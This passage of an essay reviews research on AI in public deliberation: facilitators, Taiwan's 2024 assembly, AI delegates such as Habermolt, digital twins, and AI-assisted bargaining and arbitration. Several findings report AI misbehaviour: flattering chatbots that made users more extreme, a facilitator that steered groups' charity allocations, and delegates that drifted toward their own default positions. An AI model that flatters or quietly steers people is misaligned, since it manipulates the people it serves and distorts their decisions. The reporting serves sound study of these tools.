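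Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Everyone in Alsobay and colleagues' groups started with facts favouring the same wrong city, whereas each member in the hiring task had facts favouring a different candidate, so there was no shared mistake to overcome. The later facilitator also used a newer model and could play devil's advocate.

However, Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote were four to five times as high in groups with a facilitator as in groups without one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from winning over a last dissenter rather than from better reasoning. The results for the private version of the facilitator fit this explanation. Its groups were as accurate as the other groups with a facilitator, but they revealed hardly more private facts about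 the best candidate than groups with no help (1.9 on average, compared with 1.7).

When there is no right answer, a facilitator's influence is harder to judge. The main study in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, the charity experiment mentioned earlier, had 225 groups of three. AI facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement, although most groups agreed so closely anyway that there was little room for improvement. But the facilitators did change where the money went. With one style of facilitator, the Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower than with no facilitator. The transcripts suggest that the AI made unusual proposals seem more established than they were by repeating them in its summaries.

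Participants still preferred having the AI and often praised it for including everyone, although the researchers found that speaking turns were no more equal with it. The change in the allocations did not show up in satisfaction scores or the measure of agreement, so an organiser needs to compare the decisions of groups with and without the facilitator to detect it. None of these three experiments included trained human facilitators, who may well steer groups too.

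### Rephrasing and Socratic questions

A gentler role for AI is to help people write to each other. In an experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2023), a language model suggested rephrasings of messages in discussions between political opponents. For example, a resident who typed "drivers don't care about anyone" might get the suggestion "I'm not sure drivers realise what losing the last bus would mean for us". According to Enríquez and colleagues, the suggestions improved mutual understanding and made people more willing to give each other a hearing, but didn't change their views on the policy.

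That result would be a failure for persuasion, but it is close to ideal for deliberation because it suggests that the AI improved the conversation without favoring a side. However, if everyone's anger comes out in the same reasonable tone, the conversation loses information about how angry people are.

A Socratic chatbot questions people before they talk to anyone else. In a 2025 experiment by Enríquez, the first author of the review, a model asked people to explain the arguments for their position and offered no information. Extreme positions became less common, and people behaved more cooperatively towards the other party. They seem to have moderated because they considered other perspectives, not because their arguments improved. They felt as much in control as people in the comparison conditions.

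The review reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to tell how much either tool would affect a real assembly. Making opinions more moderate isn't always an improvement. Someone who wants a ramp on every bus holds an extreme position in a town where most people oppose the cost, but may be right. The questions also have to be genuine rather than flattering. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots that flattered people's opinions made those people more extreme and more certain, and people thought these chatbots were unbiased.

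### Translation and facts

The largest multilingual deliberation on the Stanford platform didn't depend on AI translation during conversation. In December 2022, 7,863 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in the metaverse in 19 languages. The platform links each room's agenda to one language, so people talked with others who shared theirs. This avoids mistranslation, but it also means a Portuguese speaker never has to answer a Hindi speaker. McKinney and Chwalisz expect AI translation to help with global assemblies despite its current shortcomings. Enríquez and colleagues warn that models trained mainly on English perform worse in other languages, which would put some people at a disadvantage in a conversation meant to include them.

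AI fact-checking is even rarer in these systems. The Stanford platform deliberately leaves false statements uncorrected, as Fishkin's human moderators do, because a moderator who corrects people soon looks like a participant. It displays arguments that experts have checked beforehand, and participants can question a panel afterwards. A false claim nobody anticipated may therefore go unanswered for an hour. A model could catch it sooner, but its mistakes would appear to have the organiser's backing.

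### Hearing people from other groups

Points raised in one room also have to reach the others. On the Stanford platform, each participant can propose a question for the experts. Participants in the room can then rank the proposals, edit them together and choose two. A program groups similar questions from all the rooms and selects a short list to represent the groups, sometimes with wording by AI. The experts can start answering within minutes.

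This passes questions upwards but does little to help people share experiences with each other. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tried to do that with recordings. An AI interviewer talked to people for 45 minutes about their lives and views on work policy. Other participants then saw a map of the interviewees, arranged by a model's prediction of how strongly each would support a proposal, and listened to clips of at least three people with different views.

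The experiment tested "losers' consent", the willingness of people who lose a decision to accept it as fair. All 181 participants voted on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, and the researchers always told them the decision had gone against them. Participants either did the interview, saw the map, did both or did neither. The map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it came about by 0.77. Support for the policies didn't measurably change.

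Those figures describe people who hadn't done the interview. For those who had, the researchers' model implies a gain in trust of only about 0.18, because the two treatments partly offset each other. Perhaps the interviewees had put more into the process and were more annoyed to lose. In a real system most people would presumably both contribute and listen, so the smaller figure may be more relevant.

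Using trust as the goal has another problem. To make the map match the outcome, the researchers chose which interviewees each person saw, so that a supporter of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. That was reasonable for an experiment, but it means trust rose even though the crowd on the screen wasn't representative.

A related tool, described in *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), has students draft a policy and watch its predicted support change. Among 44 students, those who could also hear the interviewees' reasons reported taking other people's perspectives more, and their drafts acknowledged more viewpoints, as measured on a scale partly based on the Discourse Quality Index. Both tools let people hear reasons but not reply to them. One of Fulay and colleagues' participants said, "I don't feel any connection to a stranger just by hearing a story".

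### Taiwan's 2024 assembly

Taiwan's online assembly of March 2024 is probably the best-known example of AI-facilitated deliberation, mainly because of Audrey Tang's account of it. Tang says the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about deepfake fraud, meaning scam advertisements that use faked images of real people. It then chose 447 people who were statistically representative of the population, and they talked in groups of ten. According to Tang, AI only facilitated, and an idea had to convince the other nine people in the group before it went any further.

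The official record, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, also reports 200,000 messages and 447 participants, and it places the event on the Stanford platform. But it gives a different topic, which is how large online platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", covering misinformation and forged media in general. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists the same four discussion topics, none of which mentions fraud or advertising.

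The participants formed 44 groups, 12 of them made up of people with digital jobs. Each group watched short videos, discussed policy options the organisers had prepared, and sent two questions to a panel of eight experts. Gelauff and colleagues list two hours of scheduled group discussion. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) reports that 436 people completed both surveys individually, one before the deliberation and one after.

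| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms use new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 86% | about 89% |
| Platforms label posts that may contain AI-generated content | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| Government heavily fines platforms for harmful misuse of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Government suspends AI systems that break the standards | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

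Support for most proposals fell slightly from a very high level. The largest change by far was a drop in support for disclosing algorithms, which suggests that people heard an objection they hadn't considered. Scores on a knowledge quiz rose from 3.5 to 4.0 correct answers. The format let people avoid the hard choice of who should bear primary responsibility for information integrity. After the discussion, 85 per cent agreed that platforms should, and 86 per cent agreed that the government should.

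The sample was less representative than Tang suggests. Organisers matched it to the population by age, gender and region, but 88 per cent of participants had a university education. They aimed for about 54 per cent to need a computer or the internet at work, to match the workforce, but 93 per cent did. Only 1,760 people had given valid responses to the 200,000 messages.

The assembly's effect on legislation is also unclear. The ministry writes that the event would "correspond to" the cabinet's recently proposed draft anti-fraud act. The draft barred online platforms from publishing fraudulent advertisements and required advertisements to disclose deepfakes. Taiwan's legislature passed the act in July 2024. Labelling AI-generated content was popular in the assembly, so the disclosure rule fits what participants wanted. But nothing in the record links any clause of the act to the assembly,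 and the government was already drafting the law and might have included the same rules anyway. The ministry also reports that international technology companies discussed the participants' opinions in April 2024 and were positive about submitting their models for evaluation.

Several of the most striking claims therefore rest on Tang's word: that the public's own ideas about fraud set the agenda, that ideas needed the agreement of a whole table, and that language models combined the groups' views. The ministry says the platform managed speaking time, encouraged quiet participants and produced transcripts, but doesn't mention AI synthesis. The consultation was still serious and led to a meeting with the companies within a month, but it was a deliberative poll on prepared options rather than an assembly that wrote a law.

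### Would people take part?

In Germany, researchers described the tasks involved in running a deliberation to a representative sample of 1,850 people and randomly varied whether an AI or a human would do them. People were less willing to take part when told that AI would do the tasks, and they expected the deliberation to be of lower quality.

People who have used AI facilitators are more positive. Participants in the charity experiment preferred having one, and those in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment rated their groups about equally well with and without it. Córdova and colleagues found that people preferred a facilitator that wrote to the whole group to one that wrote to each person privately. Some disliked not knowing what the others had been told.

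These findings are compatible with the German one, because they come from paid volunteers who had already agreed to join an online study, while the German experiment asked people about an invitation. An assembly could satisfy everyone who attends and still put off many of the people it invites. If reluctance is greatest among people who distrust AI, which seems likely, it would do the most damage to an assembly about AI, because the people with the strongest objections would be missing. Organisers could reduce the problem by offering some rooms with a human facilitator, then compare who chooses each type of room.

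### A thousand conversations

If 10,000 residents discuss the town's transport plan in 1,000 groups of ten, and an AI summarises each group's discussion for the others, it is unclear whether the public has deliberated as a whole or only as 1,000 separate groups.

One answer is that the public has deliberated, because what matters is that reasons circulate. Even Fishkin's Deliberation Day, which is meant for a whole country, consists of small groups. Tang makes this case for the Taiwanese assembly, arguing that 447 people in one room can't listen to each other but can talk in groups of ten while language models "weave their viewpoints" together. On this view, if the nurse's point about the night shift reaches the other 999 groups and they take it seriously, the town has considered it, even though hardly anyone has met her.

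The other answer starts from who has talked to whom. If 10,000 residents talk in 1,000 groups of ten, each group contains 45 pairs of people, for a total of 45,000. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the about 50 million possible pairs. People in different groups learn each other's views only through summaries, which tend to leave things out, and they can't ask each other what they meant. McKinney and Chwalisz think that AI systems for finding common ground stretch the meaning of deliberation when people don't interact directly, and the same objection applies to the links between groups. The groups also aren't fully independent if one AI facilitates them all, since it could steer them all the same way, as a single AI interviewer could.

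The second answer is right about a process in which summaries go only to the organiser. Groups deliberate internally, and their views are then aggregated. Taiwan's assembly looks much like this, because the official account describes questions going to experts but no step in which one group had to respond to another's arguments.

The first answer becomes more plausible if arguments return to the groups. Each group could receive the best objection to its position from elsewhere, discuss it and send a reply. Organisers could also reshuffle people between rounds. If everyone repeats the points they have heard, and people who know the same point are never put in the same group, a point that one person knows can reach 10 people after one round, 100 after two and all 10,000 after four. In real conversations, people would fail to pass on many points. Even in groups of five, Alsobay and colleagues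 found that most groups without help had at least one member who added nothing new.

An organiser could test whether the AI is connecting the groups by choosing half of them at random to receive arguments from other groups, while the rest talk in isolation. If the connected groups take up considerations they hadn't raised themselves, and their members' choices change accordingly, arguments from one group are influencing another. If both halves end up with the same opinions for the same reasons, the town's 1,000 conversations have in effect stayed separate.

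## AI delegates and simulated publics

AI can cut the work of reading 10,000 comments to minutes, but 10,000 people still have to write them, read the result and return when the discussion moves on. Low and colleagues point out that an AI mediator barely reduces this effort. Most people don't make it even once. Kosters's *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination* cites US survey data in which only 9 per cent of Americans attended a public meeting about a local issue in the year to September 2023.

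Suppose the night-shift nurse has no time to follow the bus consultation. She could instruct an AI delegate, an agent that speaks for her and that she can correct. The council could instead use a model that predicts her opinion from past data, such as her answers to an old survey, without asking her about the bus. Researchers often call this a "digital twin". Or the council could tell a language model to play "a night-shift hospital worker", an invented persona that represents a type of person rather than a specific individual.

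Delegates, digital twins and invented personas all produce fluent text about late buses, so they are easy to confuse. Only the delegate acts on the nurse's instructions. A digital twin is a model of her that may be accurate or inaccurate, while an invented persona doesn't represent her at all.

### How Habermolt works

Habermolt, which Low and colleagues described in May 2026, is a public website where AI delegates take part in deliberations for absent users.

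1. The agent interviews its user and writes what seems worth keeping into a "memory", a free-text document that it uses in every deliberation.
2. The user sets a "heartbeat", which determines how often the agent looks for new deliberations. It joins those where it judges that its memory is good enough to represent the user. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews them about that topic first.
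3. The agent writes a short opinion on the user's behalf.
4. It reads the other agents' opinions and can add a candidate group statement.
5. It ranks all the candidates, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the agents' rankings.
6. The user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement the agent wrote, or withdraw the opinion. The platform then recalculates the result.

The process has no rounds and no automatic end. When an agent adds a statement, the software places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next look. Each user gets a weekly email about the recent action that a language model selects as most likely to misrepresent them.

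The agents read one another's opinions but don't reply to them, so they deliberate only in a limited sense. The process is closer to a continuous vote in which the voters' agents also write the options.

### What the trial found

By the time of the report, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations, about 15 per agent. The opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues used embeddings to measure the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

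Agents that users ran on their own software were just as alike (0.747), and longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive, most likely because an agent with little information gives the language model's default answer. The comparison is fairly weak, though, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and those may have concerned different questions. It also measures variety rather than accuracy, so a highly original opinion could still be one the user would reject.

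Users were supposed to catch such mistakes, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents ever revised one. Some of the rest may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suggest in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that people don't bother to check an agent when the outcome won't change anything. Editing an agent's memory changes only what it writes in future, so a user whose agent has made the same mistake in 15 deliberations has to find and fix each one.

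### How people feel about being represented

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, participants argued their own case in a group with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the group. In the last, a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget itself.

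People rated taking part themselves 7.6 out of 10 on average, the delegate 6.9 and the single model 6.1. They rated the delegate about as fair as taking part themselves. The paper's headline figure, from a questionnaire after each process, is that delegates closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. The same calculation gives about 58 per cent for the ten-point ratings and 40 per cent for ratings during the discussion, so the delegate's advantage over the single model is real but its size is uncertain. Participants never tried a discussion with other humans, and they were evenly split when asked how that would compare with having a delegate.

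Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". The team's 5,947 simulated discussions suggest how that could happen. Agents had more influence over the final budget if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferred figures. Speaking later also increased an agent's influence, as did running on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models tested. Giving every resident one delegate therefore doesn't make their influence equal, even when all the delegates report residents' views correctly.

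### Invented personas

Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a system that needs no human participants. Given a policy scenario, a language model proposes stakeholders, each with a demographic identity and a set of values. These simulated stakeholders then debate under formal rules. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and the system treats an unanswered objection as conceded. After the debate, the system reports how each proposal fares under several value systems, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

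Habermolt's ranking always produces a winner, whereas KITA AI can report that the personas failed to agree, and why. For the bus route, it might report that a nurse and a warehouse manager can't both be satisfied because their shifts start at the same time. That would help a council plan whom to consult. But the disagreement is between personas a model generated, and the paper doesn't test whether real stakeholders disagree in the same way. If the model leaves out wheelchair users, no later stage can add them. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that nobody should regard the output as consultation with the population.

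Personas are easier to defend as prompts for people who are already deliberating. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool that follows a live transcript of an assembly, identifies three kinds of people who are missing, and suggests questions they might ask. In student assemblies on sustainability, the tool often identified the staff who would have to carry out the proposals. *EJAI* (2026), a tool for debates about data centres, gives two personas the same evidence but opposite stances, and labels them as ways of arguing rather than as people. In both cases, someone can still ask the real facilities staff or neighbours.

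### Practising on predicted people

Students use Agora to draft policies and watch predicted support change. Each avatar represents one of 90 real interviewees, although the tool looks like a persona system. A model uses each interview to predict how strongly that person would support the latest draft. Agora is meant to teach people to find consensus, so a wrong prediction does less harm than it would in a vote.

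Ravi and colleagues found that predicted support rose from around 50 per cent to 70–75 per cent, whether or not the students could hear the interviewees' reasons. Students who saw only the numbers sometimes raised predicted support by writing vaguely, and one admitted to "trying to convolute the statement".

The model correctly predicted the interviewees' positions 82 per cent of the time, but the researchers checked this only on the two policies discussed in the interviews. They had no real votes on the students' revised drafts, so the accuracy of the feedback students were learning from is unknown.

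### How well models predict a person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since updated it with newer models. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers then asked a model to predict participants' answers that it hadn't seen.

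| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Survey answers to other questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting people's answers from their age, sex, race and politics was barely one percentage point more accurate than giving everybody the same answer, while using their interviews was about ten points more accurate. Much of that gain survived when the researchers deleted 80 per cent of each transcript (67.1 per cent). This is encouraging for AI delegates, because few people will talk to one for two hours.

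The last row matters because people don't always answer consistently. Some studies divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency, which here would turn 72.8 per cent into 92 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the widely quoted 85 per cent for interview-based agents is such a ratio, not the share of answers the agents got right.

Other tests are less favourable. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models only demographic details and compared their answers with a lookup table of what people with those details usually answer. None of the models beat the best simple method on US attitudes, and all four were 11 to 22 percentage points worse on values across 63 countries. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that personality models with a low average error were often just predicting something close to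 the average person, which works well for most people but not for unusual ones.

An AI delegate may vote differently from the person it represents even when that person has taught it their views. In a Stanford class described in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, thirty students taught agents their views on corporate governance. The agents matched their students' votes on ten shareholder proposals 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a coin toss. Two agents matched all ten votes. One of their students had asked the agent for the hardest possible questions, and the other had told the agent to argue back. Two students are too few to show that these methods work, but both methods make the agent look for gaps in what it has been taught.

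*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in 2022. Models trained on these choices predicted people's other choices better than a rule that assumed left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. The rule is a weak baseline, but it resembles an election in which voters must choose between two whole programmes.

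### Too uniform within groups, too different between them

Predicting a group's answers is easier than predicting each member's, because individual errors can cancel out. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its model got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions, it assigned about 4.5 per cent of people to the wrong answer, only slightly better than the roughly 5.6 per cent from using the national average for every group.

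Simulated groups can have both of the faults researchers complain about: models flatten people, making them too alike, and also caricature them. In Park and colleagues' simulations from demographic details, answers varied only 70 per cent as much as real ones, yet the average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology was 0.57, compared with a true figure of 0.26. The model gave members of the same group similar answers and exaggerated the differences between groups. Adding the interviews and surveys reduced both distortions, raising the variation to 87 per cent and cutting the correlation to 0.38.

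Chen and colleagues report an extreme case in which political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but roughly 67 per cent in one simulation. More capable models were no more accurate.

This fault is particularly bad in a tool for finding agreement. In a simulated town, the night workers would all want the western route and the pensioners would all want the eastern one. The simulation would leave out people whose views cross the divide, such as the pensioner whose daughter works at the warehouse. Running Polis on the simulated votes would therefore show a more divided town than the real one. If a council only needs a rough idea of a group's opinions, it may do better to ask the model for percentages than to have it simulate individuals. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence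 that models describe the spread of opinion in a group better than they simulate it.

### How 82 per cent accuracy can reverse a result

Suppose 10,000 residents each have a delegate, and 55 per cent of the residents support a proposal. The delegates misclassify 25 per cent of supporters as opponents and 10 per cent of opponents as supporters.

| | Residents | Reported as supporting | Reported as opposing |
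|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 5,500 | 4,125 | 1,375 |
| Opponents | 4,500 | 450 | 4,050 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,575 | 5,425 |

The delegates are right about 8,175 people, or about 82 per cent, which makes them as accurate as Agora's predictions. But they report 46 per cent support, so the proposal fails.

The cause is that the errors are lopsided. If *p* is true support, *a* the share of supporters misread and *b* the share of opponents misread, reported support is

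*r* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

If the delegates had the same overall accuracy but equal error rates of about 18 per cent, they would report 53 per cent support, which understates the majority but doesn't reverse it. Lopsided errors are likely whenever a model favours one answer by default, and adding more residents won't correct them.

The council can correct them by asking people. If it contacts a random sample of residents and compares their answers with their delegates' reports, it can estimate *a* and *b* and then calculate

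*p* = (*r* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*) = (0.4575 − 0.10) / 0.65 = 0.55

A council with a good random sample could use the sample alone as a poll. A model's predictions may still improve the estimate, since Gudiño-Rosero found that a random sample combined with predictions estimated overall opinion more accurately than the sample alone. But the result is trustworthy because of the real answers, so a council that uses delegates can ask fewer people but still has to ask some.

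### A delegate that is always right

Now suppose the delegate's predictions are always correct. The nurse favours the eastern route, which passes her hospital, but her delegate predicts that she would switch to the western route if she studied the question and learned about the hospital shuttle. It votes for the western route while she sleeps. The vote matches the view she would have reached after careful thought, although she hasn't done that thinking.

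Knowing how someone would vote doesn't give anyone permission to vote for them. A man who can predict his wife's vote perfectly still can't fill in her ballot. The nurse could give permission, and *One Person, One Bot* (2025) compares an AI delegate to a lawyer whom a client employs for their expertise. That comparison works well for a delegate she appointed, but not for a model of her that a council built from old survey data.

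**Accountability.** A client can usually tell when a lawyer has ignored their instructions. The nurse can't check the vote against her considered view, because she hasn't formed one, so she can't tell a perfect delegate from a biased one. This is worrying because, in simulated votes, *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) found that models told to give weight to people's long-term interests moved towards their own default positions on topics without clear agreement, though they agreed more with experts where experts had a consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that an ordinary vote makes people's equality visible, since everyone can understand how it works.

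**Learning.** *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that people can't develop civic virtue by handing politics to an agent, and that changing one's mind through contact with opponents is valuable in itself. People also find out less if they all delegate, and a considered view depends partly on what others have found out. For example, a nurse who looked into her town's shuttle service might notice that it stops running before her shift ends, which nobody else knew.

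A perfect delegate already allows for her changing her mind, so the vote would be the same. But she might reach a different view if she talked first to the warehouse manager than if she talked first to the bus operator, and the delegate has to choose one of these imaginary conversations for her. Many people also start without a clear view. Some of the Stanford students weren't sure what they thought, and Free Systems reports that it sometimes felt as though they were letting the AI do their thinking.

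Lafont objected to deferring blindly to strangers who had deliberated. The nurse is deferring just as blindly to a version of herself who has deliberated, although this is easier to accept. The delegate could mostly fix this by telling her about the shuttle and asking what she now thinks.

Defenders of delegates reply that this is the wrong comparison. Low and Duys accept that a prediction isn't a mandate and that civic skills could decay, but they point out that most decisions are already made without the people they affect. Without a delegate, the nurse would have been asleep while other people chose the route, rather than attending an assembly. An imperfect delegate that she can correct gives her more influence than she would otherwise have.

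This is a strong argument for adding AI delegates where nobody would otherwise have consulted the public, but not for cancelling an assembly because delegates are cheaper. Low and Duys say they don't want to replace people who already take part, but a council short of money may do so anyway.

The usual compromise is for the delegate to advise and the person to decide. Kosters wants "a delegate on a leash", with clear human confirmation, and Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* recommends treating AI as one adviser among many. For a Californian with a 128-page voter guide, reading a recommendation and its reasons is much better than guessing. But confirmation requires people to come back, and on Habermolt most didn't. A council that counts only confirmed opinions will still not hear from most of the residents who don't take part now, while one that counts every opinion will be treating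 some unchecked text as public opinion. A council could report confirmed and unconfirmed opinions separately, and use the unconfirmed ones to decide whom to contact.

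## Bargaining, arbitration and verified agreements

The deal in which one district gets the bus and the other a library didn't require anyone to change their mind. It can still fail, even if both districts have deliberated for two weekends and can explain each other's position perfectly. The west may not trust the eastern councillors to vote for the library once the buses are running, and a court is unlikely to enforce a promise about how a councillor will vote. The east may hide how much it would give up for the bus, hoping to concede less. Better listening won't solve these problems, because none of them is a misunderstanding.

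AI might help here in a different way, by making deals cheaper to find, settle and check.

### Coase and the cost of a deal

The economic argument goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which argued that people can settle harms between themselves if bargaining is cheap enough.

Suppose the bus company leaves its engines idling all night beside 300 homes. The noise costs each household the equivalent of £100 a year, or £30,000 in total. The company could switch the engines off if it used electric heaters, which cost £20,000 a year. If the households have a right to quiet, the company buys the heaters, because compensating everyone would cost more. If the company has a right to idle, the households can offer it £25,000 a year to buy the heaters, and both sides gain. The engines are switched off either way, but in the second case the households pay.

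Economists call the costs of finding the other party, negotiating and enforcing the result "transaction costs". The heaters create a net gain of £10,000, so if meetings and lawyers cost £12,000, the households won't make their offer and the noise will continue. Governments often impose a general rule instead, such as a ban on idling, which is cheap to apply but treats a depot beside 300 homes the same as one in an empty field.

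Coase's argument depends on clear rights, enforceable deals and bargaining that takes little time or money. Even then, who starts with the right can affect both the result and who pays, because some households may not have £83 to spare, and people tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. The argument also depends on each side knowing roughly what the other would accept, which is the hardest condition for AI to meet.

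### Agents that bargain for everyone

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that AI agents could reduce transaction costs enough for whole populations to bargain. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma posts a high price for diesel vehicles to enter their street. A delivery truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour and chooses the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the road.

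Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK research agency ARIA, has similar hopes for agents that find partners, negotiate and verify on people's behalf. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on AI agents in markets, also predicts that transaction costs will fall dramatically, but says the results will depend on how capable the agents are and whether they can work across platforms.

Krier doesn't think bargaining can replace government. Courts still have to enforce contracts, the law has to forbid some actions no matter how much someone would pay, and deciding who starts with which right remains a political choice. Nobody can enforce a contract against the state itself, either, so it can go back on its promises. Krier hopes that public records of deals would make doing so more embarrassing, which seems right, but embarrassment is a much weaker constraint than enforcement.

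Inequality is a more serious difficulty. Krier suggests public credits so that everyone can afford a good agent, and equal votes instead of prices for questions such as a neighbourhood's character. But people with equally good agents would still differ in wealth. A family that needs cash may accept a low fee for putting up with diesel fumes, so trucks will tend to go through poorer streets even if every agent bargains perfectly. Krier acknowledges the same effect in the case of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights to a factory.

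### Six tools and how three of them would work

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research organisation Forethought, breaks the general idea down into six tools that someone could build, described roughly in order of how achievable they are today.

| Tool | A use in the town |
|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | A system interviews 300 residents privately and revises a proposal until most can live with it |
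| Automated negotiation | Each district's delegate looks for a deal on the bus and the library |
| Cheap arbitration | An AI decides whether the east has kept its side of the deal |
| Background networking | Night workers who could share a minibus find out about each other |
| Structured transparency | An oversight body's software compares the council's public claims with its internal records |
| Confidential verification | The bus company proves that a route loses money without publishing its accounts |

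The Habermas Machine already does a version of fast facilitation. Negotiation, arbitration and verification deal more directly with hidden wishes, distrust and broken promises.

**Automated negotiation**

1. Each district's delegate reads the relevant documents and asks its own side about priorities it is unsure of.
2. The delegate chooses a strategy, and goes back to its side if something important comes up that it can't judge.
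3. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator, which can hear private information from one side without passing it to the other.
4. The mediator searches for packages that both sides should like. It might add an earlier first bus to the library deal.
5. Each delegate takes the proposal home with an explanation of the trade-offs and of why it would be hard to get more.

People can try this now on small matters, such as the temperature of an office. Forethought thinks that high-stakes negotiation needs better security than anyone can currently provide, and that nobody yet knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its user's deeper interests rather than please the user in the short term.

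**Arbitration**

1. Before anyone signs, the system extracts the main terms, points out unclear ones and asks both sides to confirm its reading.
2. If a dispute arises, it gathers documents and records and interviews both sides.
3. It considers the case from several viewpoints, including legal precedent and each party's own, and simulates a debate where they conflict.
4. It gives a decision with detailed reasons.
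5. If the parties have agreed to this, it releases money that a third party has been holding in escrow.
6. Either side can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human auditors, and can ultimately go to court.

According to Forethought, language models can already do basic versions of the first four steps. They are much less reliable when evidence about real-world events conflicts, and the losing side also needs grounds to believe that the system was neutral. Forethought suggests running an AI arbitrator alongside a human one and comparing their decisions before relying on the AI. Escrow can hold the east's money but not its councillors' votes, which is why the library deal needs a clause that moves the bus route.

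**Confidential verification**

1. The council and the bus company agree on the questions, such as whether the early service really loses money.
2. An AI auditor examines the company's records and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
3. The auditor reports its answers, along with how complete the records seemed and whether anyone tried to mislead it.
4. Both sides receive the report, and the auditor's operator deletes the company's data.

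This is the furthest from practical use. The company could feed the auditor convincing false accounts, and it has to trust the auditor not to leak the real ones. Forethought suggests starting with financial audits and supply chains.

### A limit on every mediator

In the negotiation sketch, each side tells a trusted mediator what it really wants, but either side may do better by lying. Economists have known since 1983 that no bargaining procedure can fully remove this problem.

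Suppose the hospital has a spare minibus and the warehouse wants one for its night staff. Giving up the minibus would cost the hospital *s*, and having it would be worth *b* to the warehouse. Measured in units of £10,000, each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own. They should trade whenever *b* is greater than *s*. If they always did, the average gain would be 1/6, or about £1,667, counting cases with no trade as zero.

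In one simple procedure, both sides name a price at the same time. If the warehouse's bid is at least as high as the hospital's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. The hospital then has a reason to ask for more than the minibus is worth to it, and the warehouse has a reason to bid less. In the best-known equilibrium, the hospital asks for ⅔*s* + ¼ and the warehouse bids ⅔*b* + 1/12. If the minibus is worth £5,000 to the hospital and £7,000 to the warehouse, the hospital asks for about £5,833 and the warehouse bids £5,500, so they don't trade, although both could have gained.

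Under these strategies, a sale happens only if the gap between *b* and *s* is at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no voluntary, self-financing procedure produces a larger average gain in this example. "Voluntary" means that neither side expects to lose by taking part, and "self-financing" means that no outsider adds money. In general, a rule that trades only when the gap is at least *d* produces an average gain of

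1/6 − *d*²/2 + *d*³/3

With *d* = 1/4, this is 9/64, or 27/32 of the possible gain. The formula also gives the result for a profit-maximising broker who controls the trade, since Myerson and Satterthwaite show that such a broker would require a gap of 1/2. Kang and Vondrák (2019) calculate how well a fixed price does in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*.

| Procedure | When they trade | Share of the possible gain |
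|---|---|---|
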